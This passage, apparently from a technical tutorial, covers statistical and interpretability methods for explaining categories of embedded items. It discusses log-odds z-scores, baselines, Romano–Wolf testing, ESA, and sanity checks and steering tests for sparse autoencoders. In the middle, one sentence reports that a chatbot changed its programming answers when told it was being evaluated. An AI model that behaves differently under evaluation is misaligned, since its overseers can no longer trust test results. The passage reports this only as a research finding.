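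People often respond by deleting common words such as "the" or by setting a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that the first also deletes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and that the second just moves the problem to words barely above the minimum. They recommend adding imaginary observations, known as a prior, to both groups and dividing the log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error:

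$$\hat\delta = \ln\frac{y_C+\alpha}{n_C+\alpha_0-y_C-\alpha} - \ln\frac{y_R+\alpha}{n_R+\alpha_0-y_R-\alpha}, \qquad z = \frac{\hat\delta}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat\delta)}}$$

For a group of $n$ items, $y$ is the number with the feature. The prior adds $\alpha_0$ imaginary items to each group, $\alpha$ of which have the feature. The variance is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four quantities inside the logarithms, so small counts make it large. Monroe and colleagues count words rather than items, but the same formula works for yes/no features. The table uses $\alpha_0 = 10$ and sets $\alpha$ to 10 times the feature's overall rate. For example, 17 of the 1,000 dishes have the feature "pasta", so its $\alpha$ is 0.17.

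In the abortion speeches, a prior based on how often senators used each word across all topics removed "the", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and brought in "alive", "infant" and "brutal". A stricter prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero, found only a few very weak differences in speeches congratulating sports teams, where nobody would expect a partisan divide.

The z-score can be too low when counts are tiny. "Lombardy" gets only 1.2 in the table. Yet if two Lombard dishes were placed at random among the 1,000, both would land in a given group of 20 only about once in 2,600 tries. For counts this low, calculating the probability exactly is better.

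Another limitation is that mutual information depends on the size of the category. In a Stanford NLP example with about 800,000 Reuters news articles, 190 are about poultry. The word "export" occurs in 49 of these, or 26%, and in only 3% of the other articles. The mutual information is still just 0.00011 bits, because so few articles are about poultry that there is very little uncertainty to reduce. Mutual information can therefore be used to rank features within a category, but not to compare scores between categories of different sizes. It also doesn't distinguish features that are more common in the category from those that are less common, so a feature that the members conspicuously lack can rank high.

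In practice, raw averages may do nearly as well. Stanford NLP's *Cluster labeling*, part of an online textbook on search, compares the two approaches on clusters of Reuters articles. Choosing the words with the highest averages produced a few more uninformative words (such as "cents" and "september") than choosing by mutual information (which included "desk"). Most words on either list described the cluster well. According to the textbook, the best labels often come from combining a comparison between clusters with a penalty for rare words, since a rare word seldom represents the whole cluster.

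### A test on features from a sparse autoencoder

Jiang and colleagues used their SAE embedding to compare sets of texts, ranking the features by the difference in shares. They tested this ranking on texts with a known difference. They compared film descriptions from one genre with 500 random descriptions from other genres, and 500 chatbot answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 judged how well the five top-ranked features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

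The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For action films, one top feature was labelled "Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations" and scored 1. For romances, "Will they/won't they writing tropes" scored 0.5. For musicals, a feature about developing a creative scenario scored 0. Jiang and colleagues also gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked it for the main difference. Its answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the ranked features did worse on genres and about equally well on tones.

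A separate experiment compared the answers of different chatbots and of the same chatbot with different instructions. The SAE method used about an eighth to just over half as many tokens as two methods based only on language models. The reduction was greatest when there were many chatbots to compare, because the SAE's features for each answer can be reused. Jiang and colleagues kept only features with a difference of more than 3 percentage points, relabelled them, and had a language model condense them into at most ten findings.

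Some of these findings resemble the "to" and "the" of the Senate speeches. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems more often contained step-by-step analysis. The answers also introduced problems with the word "The" more often and used ordinary punctuation more heavily. These last two differences may be real, since a second model checked how often each property occurred, but they are not very informative. A z-score would not necessarily remove them, because it measures how certain a difference is, not whether anyone would care about it.

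### Compared with what?

Every measure here except the raw mean or share needs a baseline. One could use all items outside the category or all items including it. For a difference in means, this choice doesn't affect the order. If the category makes up a share $s$ of all items, then

$$m_k(C) - m_k(\text{all}) = (1-s)\,\big(m_k(C) - m_k(R)\big)$$

so every label's difference shrinks by the same factor.

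The kind of items in the baseline matters much more. In the first table, "food" has a difference of only 0.02 because the baseline consists of other dishes. If the baseline were a random sample of Wikipedia articles, its mean for "food" might be 0.03, so the difference would be 0.57 and "food" would rank first. If the baseline were other dishes from northern Italy, "Italian cuisine" would fall towards the bottom. A reader needs to know the baseline to interpret the list, so an explanation should name it, for example "compared with dishes from four other countries".

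Ideally, the baseline resembles the category in everything except the property of interest. When Monroe and colleagues compared how female and male senators spoke about abortion, they used only Democrats. The Democrats had more women in the Senate, so comparing all women with all men would partly have compared the parties. The clearest difference was whether a senator spoke of a woman or a mother. With SAE text embeddings, the texts should also be similar in length, or many unrelated features will appear distinctive of the longer ones.

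With several comparison groups, one has to decide whether to average them. Jiang and colleagues instead subtract the highest share found in any other group:

$$\text{score}_k = p_k(\text{target}) - \max_{j}\, p_k(j)$$

Using the maximum across the other groups as the baseline identifies what is unique to the target. For example, Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest model. With an average as the baseline, a habit that Grok-4 shared with one other model could still have ranked high. The maximum is the wrong choice if shared habits also matter, because a single similar group can remove a feature from the list.

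When one category contains another, comparing the two does not separate distinct groups. For example, all Lombard dishes are also Italian dishes. Stanford NLP notes that labels for a cluster in a hierarchy must distinguish it from its parent and children as well as its siblings. Comparing Italian dishes with French and Spanish ones would give labels for the parent category, and comparing Lombard dishes with other Italian ones would give labels for the child.

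### Small categories

Chance differences are larger in small categories. If 5% of all items have a yes/no feature, the probability that at least two items in a random set of four have it is 1.4%. In an embedding with 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 140 would be shared by at least half of the set by chance. In a random set of 20 items, a feature would almost never reach that share.

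The Bhattacharyya distance has the same problem. For $n$ words drawn at random from a normally distributed dimension, the expected distance is roughly $1/(4n)$, or 0.0125 for 20 words and 0.0027 for 91. Şenel and colleagues added up each category's distances over all 300 dimensions and compared the totals with the total for a random set of 91 words, the average category size. "Metals" had the highest total, which they attribute to its relatively few, closely related words. Some of its lead may come from the small number of words alone. A random set of the same size would have been a better baseline for each category.

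With very few members, the share that have a feature is best printed as a count, such as "pasta: 1 of 4 dishes".

### Ranking thousands of features

The more features one ranks, the more likely some are to reach the top by chance. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ between two groups. If a test detects all 100 and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 9,900, it selects 595 features, 83% of which are false positives.

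The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses many real differences. Carlson uses a less strict method by Romano and Wolf, which keeps the probability of $k$ or more false findings at or below 5%. With $k=5$, it allows up to four false findings in order to detect more real differences.

The method estimates how large the differences would be by chance. Let $X_{ij}$ be what text $i$ contributes to the difference for feature $j$, and $\bar X_j$ the average contribution. A computer repeatedly calculates

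$$S_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_j)$$

with a new random number $\xi_i$ for each text, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the average removes any real difference, so only chance variation remains. All the features of a text share the same $\xi_i$, which preserves the correlations between them. Each time, the computer records the $k$-th largest $S_j$, ignoring signs. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these records exceed. If at least $k$ features pass, further rounds can lower the threshold for the rest.

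Carlson also recommends dividing each difference by its standard error first. A feature active in half of the texts has a variance of 0.25, and one active in 1% has a variance of about 0.01. Without this step, the common features would largely determine the threshold, and differences in rare features would seldom pass it.

Carlson applied the method to an experiment in which some households read an expert's account of how pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The next day, they explained inflation in their own words. An SAE supplied 5,420 yes/no features for 758 answers. With $k=5$, 162 features differed between the groups, compared with 106 with $k=1$ and 97 with the Bonferroni correction. In a second experiment, in which people read a news article of their choice, 17 features differed with $k=5$ and three with each of the stricter tests. Those three were of little interest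 (one marked the word "a" or "an" before "result"), but the 17 included features for supply and demand and for labour shortages.

A larger $k$ always allows more findings, so researchers should choose it before they see the results. The mathematical guarantee also holds only for small $k$. Carlson suggests checking the guarantee with placebo tests, in which researchers assign the texts to two groups at random and count the findings, all of which must be false.

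This method works for a category only if the category was not derived from the same features. A clustering program groups items with similar vectors, so the members will differ from other items in some features, and a test on those vectors would only confirm that the program grouped similar items. The method's guarantee also applies only to large samples, so for a category of 20 dishes, a simpler placebo test may be more reliable. This test draws 1,000 random sets of 20 dishes from the whole collection, records the largest standardised difference of any feature in each set, and keeps only the features whose difference in the real category exceeds 95% of these maximums.

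A feature can pass such a test without being important, because with a million texts a difference of half a percentage point would usually pass. Carlson therefore uses the test only to select features, then ranks the selected features by the size of the difference. This also makes sense for explaining categories.

| Question | Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| What do the members have, on average? | category mean or share | ranks labels that fit everything too high |
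| What do all the members share? | a yes for every member | one wrong answer removes a label |
| What do they have more of than the baseline? | difference in means or shares | common features can rank high by chance |
| In which dimensions do their values stand out, by level or spread? | Bhattacharyya distance | ignores direction; fails if a variance is 0 |
| Which feature best predicts membership? | mutual information | ignores direction; not comparable between categories of different sizes |
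| Which relative differences have the most evidence? | log-odds z-score with a prior | grows with the number of items; too harsh for tiny counts |
| Which differences are unlikely to be luck? | Romano–Wolf or placebo test | selects features without ranking them by importance |

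## Testing whether the explanation reflects what the model represents

If a ranked list of labels is meant to explain the labelled vectors themselves, arithmetic is enough to check it. If it is meant to explain another model, someone has to examine that model.

### One product per dimension

Scale every vector to length 1. The cosine similarity of two items is then a sum with one product for each label:

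$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_k u_k v_k$$

Suppose one dish has the values 0.6 for "italian cuisine" and 0.8 for "dumplings", and another has 0.8 for "italian cuisine" and 0.6 for "desserts". Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, all of it from "italian cuisine". This breakdown is exact because the similarity is always the sum of the products for each label.

For a category, one can average over all pairs of members. If $m_k$ is the category mean of the scaled vectors and $n$ the number of members, label $k$ contributes

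$$c_k = \frac{n^2 m_k^2 - \sum_i x_{ik}^2}{n(n-1)}$$

to the average similarity of two different members. Ranking labels by $c_k$ can give a different order from ranking them by $m_k$. Take the three labels from the earlier example, each with a mean of 0.05 over ten members. The label that all ten share contributes 0.0025, and the one that five of them share contributes 0.0022. The label with a value of 0.5 for a single member contributes nothing, because no second member has it. Raising that value to 0.6 would give the label the highest mean of the three, but its contribution would still be zero.

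Negative values cause another mismatch. If every member has the value −0.3 on some axis, that axis adds as much to their similarity as one on which they all have 0.3, but a list sorted by the mean would put the negative axis at the bottom.

The same arithmetic can also explain EVE's mistake in the film query, where it picked *Final Destination* as the intruder instead of *Children of Men*. Let $f$ and $c$ be the scaled vectors of these two films and $t$ the sum of the other three. Both films' totals include their similarity to each other, which cancels, so the difference between the totals is

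$$\sum_k (f_k - c_k)\,t_k$$

EVE chose *Final Destination* because this sum was negative. If none of the other three films has the label "films shot in vancouver", the label adds nothing to the sum and can only have counted against *Final Destination* indirectly, by making its vector longer before scaling and so shrinking its other values. "Post-apocalyptic films" counts directly in favour of *Children of Men*, because *I Am Legend* shares it. Sorting these products would test Qureshi and Greene's suspicion about locations, although it would miss any effect on vector length.

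### When the labelled vectors stand in for another model

Suppose someone uses EVE's labels to explain why GloVe places 20 Italian dishes close together. The products above add up to EVE's similarities, not GloVe's. One can compute the cosine for each pair of dishes in both embeddings and correlate the results. If the correlation is low, EVE's labels don't explain GloVe's similarities. Even if it is high, the two sets of similarities may be alike for different reasons.

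Dishes that match the group in cuisine or ingredient, but not both, can help show which of the two GloVe uses to group them. If GloVe groups dishes by cuisine, an Italian rice dish should be closer to the group than a Chinese noodle dish. If it groups them by ingredient and the group is mostly pasta, the noodle dish should be closer.

Such checks are needed even when the labelled vectors perform well. ESA's similarities could agree with human judgement without its Wikipedia titles capturing what the texts mean. Stein and Anderka (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, tested a version of the assumption that good performance shows the titles capture meaning. They call it the concept hypothesis and attribute it to Gabrilovich and Markovitch. According to this hypothesis, ESA works because each Wikipedia article describes exactly one concept and the concepts are independent of one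 another.

They replaced Wikipedia with collections that lack these properties. One consisted of Wikipedia articles merged at random in groups of ten, so that no document had a single topic. Another contained Reuters news stories, and a third contained vectors filled with random numbers from a normal distribution. The first test used 50 Australian news documents, which form 1,225 pairs. Eight to twelve people had rated the similarity of each pair. The second test used TREC-8, a standard test of search engines with 528,155 documents and 50 queries. The table gives the results with 10,000 dimensions.

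| Source of the dimensions | News pairs, correlation with people | TREC-8, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.784 | 0.160 |
| Merged Wikipedia articles | 0.767 | 0.168 |
| Reuters news | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Wikipedia without idf | 0.724 | 0.141 |
| Random numbers | 0.716 | 0.132 |
| Plain word vectors, no ESA | 0.717 | 0.110 |

Merging the articles made little difference, and Reuters did at least as well as Wikipedia. Stein and Anderka conclude that the concept hypothesis is false. Most of Wikipedia's advantage on the news pairs disappears without idf, the part of the weighting that favours rare words. The plain word vectors don't use idf, so the table can't show whether they would have done as well as ESA with it.

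The same two researchers also published closely related work, and Egozi and colleagues, who include both inventors of ESA, objected that it covered only one application, text similarity, and one tiny, uniform set of 50 news documents. They suggested that this might explain why a news collection came first. The TREC-8 results address the objection about size. In those results the merged articles come first instead of Reuters, which is no better for the concept hypothesis. With only 50 queries, the small differences among the top three rows may be due to chance.

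The reply also points out that using Wikipedia makes the dimensions readable, which can help both researchers and users. This is the stronger argument for using it, and the experiments don't contradict it. A document merged from ten random articles works about as well as a single article when used as a dimension, but its ten unrelated titles don't provide a usable label.

### Why random vectors preserve similarity

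The random vectors did nearly as well as plain word vectors on the news pairs for a mathematical reason. Let $r$ be a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x$ and $y$ be the word vectors of two texts. The new dimension gives the texts the values $r \cdot x$ and $r \cdot y$. The expected product of these values is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r\cdot x)(r\cdot y)\big] = \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[r_i r_j]\,x_i y_j = \sum_i x_i y_i = x\cdot y$$

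because $\mathbb{E}[r_i r_j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. A single random dimension gives a very noisy estimate of the dot product, but averaging over many removes the noise. With $m$ dimensions, normally distributed numbers and texts of length 1 with a cosine of $c$, the typical error is $\sqrt{(1+c^2)/m}$. For a cosine of 0.5, that is 0.035 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.011 with 10,000.

The news results fit this well. With random vectors, the correlation was 0.703 for 1,000 dimensions, 0.716 for 10,000 and 0.717 from 50,000 upwards, which is the score of the plain word vectors. On TREC-8, the score should have approached 0.110 as the number of dimensions grew, but it rose from 0.109 to 0.132. Random projection alone doesn't account for that gain.

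These scores would be the same whatever names the dimensions had, so they can't show that the labels are right. Neither can the classifier agreement that Simhi and Markovitch measured.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers have often taken good test scores as evidence that an SAE has found the features a language model really uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by training SAEs in which some parts stay random. They compared three such baselines with ordinary SAEs:

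- **Frozen decoder:** the directions $d_i$ that rebuild the activation stay random, while the encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each $d_i$ can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In the interpretability test, a language model described each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most strongly. Using only the description, the model then predicted which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Its accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the best baseline.

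The next table gives other results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well one feature, or five together, predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text. Guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
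| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The two baseline scores come from different SAEs, and no single baseline is close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

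The editing test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of its people. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore a weak result. In a later layer of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509, so the test hardly distinguishes any of them from making no change.

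The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can move a good way towards real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This movement can't fully explain the decoder's scores, though. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-feature probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

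They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right. A feature of a partly random SAE can still have an accurate label, since the label only has to predict which texts activate the feature. But an accurate label doesn't show that the language model treats the feature's direction as a unit.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs got similar interpretability scores whether the model's weights were trained or random. This is probably because even an untrained model's activations depend on the words it receives, so features can track those words. The features' labels would then describe the text correctly even though the model had learned nothing.

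Some measures do pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features to concepts that people have marked in images. For CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the matching scores fell sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs. So the problem is at least partly in the usual measures, although this result for images may not carry over to language.

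Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some frequent and others rare. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. If SAEs trained on a real model's activations behave the same way, a rare concept may have no feature of its own, in which case the explanation of a category will leave it out even if the model represents it.

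### Training the autoencoder again

If a feature reflects something in the language model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

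The stable features matter much more to the model. Removing them from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number roughly makes up for the unstable features' lower activity. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively, so an unstable feature is more likely to stand for a fragment of spelling than for a subject.

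Unstable features together span much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. But each run divides the region differently, which is the rotation problem of dense embeddings on a smaller scale. A label written for an unstable feature in one SAE may therefore fit no single feature in another.

Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching features was 2.2% with 5 million tokens, 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close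 to that of the reference. In one pair with only moderate agreement, the feature from the SAE trained on fewer tokens represented medical topics, while its partner represented mathematical expressions and code.

The 75% for GPT-2 came from a looser test on SAEs trained with equal amounts of data, so these percentages are not comparable with it. The SAEs here also seem to have shared their starting values, because both features have the same index number in two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print. Agreement could be lower still with different starting values, which these percentages don't test.

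A similarity score also needs to be compared with the score for random directions, because the best match among thousands of random directions already has a cosine well above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, in some cases with little training, reconstruction seemed to have converged but the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the value for random directions.

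For a category explanation, one can train a second SAE, label its features separately and compare the two ranked lists. This is practical for a small model, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. Because most of the GPT-2 features recurred either almost always or almost never, even one or two extra runs should be informative. A label that recurs is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still describe the text rather than anything the model uses.

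If many labels do not reappear across training runs, one could build an SAE from features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. EVE and ESA have no random start, so the closest equivalent to a new training run is to rebuild the vectors from a different year's copy of Wikipedia.

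### Resampling the members

A list can also depend on a few members of the category. For a category of 20 dishes, we can test this by drawing 20 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputing the ranking. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each label reaches the top ten. Any given dish will be missing from about 36% of the samples, since $(19/20)^{20} = 0.36$, so a label that only one dish has can make the list at most about 64% of the time.

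A label that appears in nearly every draw doesn't depend on one or two members, but it may still be uninformative. The label for recorded pronunciations would probably appear in nearly every draw of British cities if most of their articles include a recorded pronunciation. Resampling also can't correct a biased selection. If someone chooses 20 famous dishes to represent Italian food, every draw will consist of famous dishes.

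### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can test whether the labels matter by keeping the vectors and randomly assigning the labels to the wrong dimensions. People then see the top ten labels from the real and shuffled versions, without being told which is which, and try to identify the category from a set of options. If they do no better with the real labels, the list doesn't describe the category to them.

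Shuffling all the labels makes the test too easy, because the shuffled list for Italian dishes would then contain labels for things like volcanoes and footballers. Shuffling only the food labels is a harder test. If the real list still does better than the shuffled one, the labels are specific enough to separate one cuisine from another.

This doesn't test whether training the SAE contributed anything, which requires a comparison with a partly random SAE labelled by the same procedure. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data, using several random starts where possible, and judging each measure separately. If the trained SAE's list identifies the category clearly better than the baselines' lists, the learned features have added information. If it doesn't, the list may still describe the texts, but it isn't evidence of what the SAE learned about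 the model.

### Deleting the top features

Deleting the listed labels tests whether they account for the grouping. For labelled vectors, this means setting the top ten labels to zero in every item, rescaling the vectors and checking whether the category's members are still closer to one another than to outsiders. A comparison run deletes ten random labels with a similar total value in the category. Without matched totals, deleting the top labels would have a larger effect just because their values are larger.

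If deleting the top labels reduces similarity within the category much more than deleting other labels does, the list names dimensions that make the category's members similar in the labelled space. A small effect is harder to interpret, because "pasta" may preserve most of the similarity after "types of pasta" is deleted. Near-duplicates should therefore be deleted as a group.

To test a language model, one has to delete the features inside it. For a set $T$ of top features, subtract their part of the activation,

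$$x' = x - \sum_{i\in T} a_i d_i$$

and let the model continue from $x'$. Then compare its errors in predicting the next word with those after deleting random features of similar strength. The texts should include some from outside the category. If the errors rise mainly on the category's texts, the model uses these features when it processes them. If they rise equally everywhere, the features are important but not specific to the category.

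### Editing a feature

One can also raise a feature and see whether the model produces what the label names. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is equivalent to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - a_f)\,d_f$$

so the rest of the activation stays as it was. If the label is "baseball", the model should bring baseball into answers to unrelated requests.

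*AxBench*, a benchmark for this kind of control, found that prompting the model to include a concept worked better than every other method, and that SAEs did worse than even simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were part of the reason. They relabelled features using users' tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A tag became a feature's label if the feature was active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. Language models scored each answer on fluency, following the request and including the concept. On the combined score, the relabelled features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

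The comparison reflects more than the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and tuned the strength of each edit separately, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all features. However, they report that features selected without the influence filter often produced the concept in their label. So some SAE features have both an accurate label and the expected effect, but we can't tell from this how common they are among all features.

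*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to ranking features by contrast. The researchers strengthened the features that best separated examples of a concept from counterexamples, which raised the success rate of steering by 4% to 16% across six concepts. Such ranking can thus help find features that affect the output, at least when good examples and counterexamples are available.

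A feature's direction can match a concept even if the feature never activates when the concept is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined SAE features whose directions matched known concepts with a cosine of at least 0.90. The share of these features that never activated when their concept was present was 9% in a well-trained SAE, 77% in a deliberately poor one, and 14% in a published SAE for GPT-2. Deleting such a feature changes nothing, because its value is already zero, but raising it by hand might still change the output. It is therefore worth checking that a feature is active on the category's members before deleting or raising it.

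For an explanation of Italian dishes, one could raise the feature labelled "Italian cuisine" while the model writes about other food, and set it to zero while the model writes about risotto. Random features should be edited by the same amount for comparison, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the text. If raising the labelled feature brings in Italian food and setting it to zero removes it, while the random edits do neither, the feature influences the output in a way that matches its label. This is good evidence that this one label is faithful, but the other labels need their own edits, and the result applies only to the edited model.
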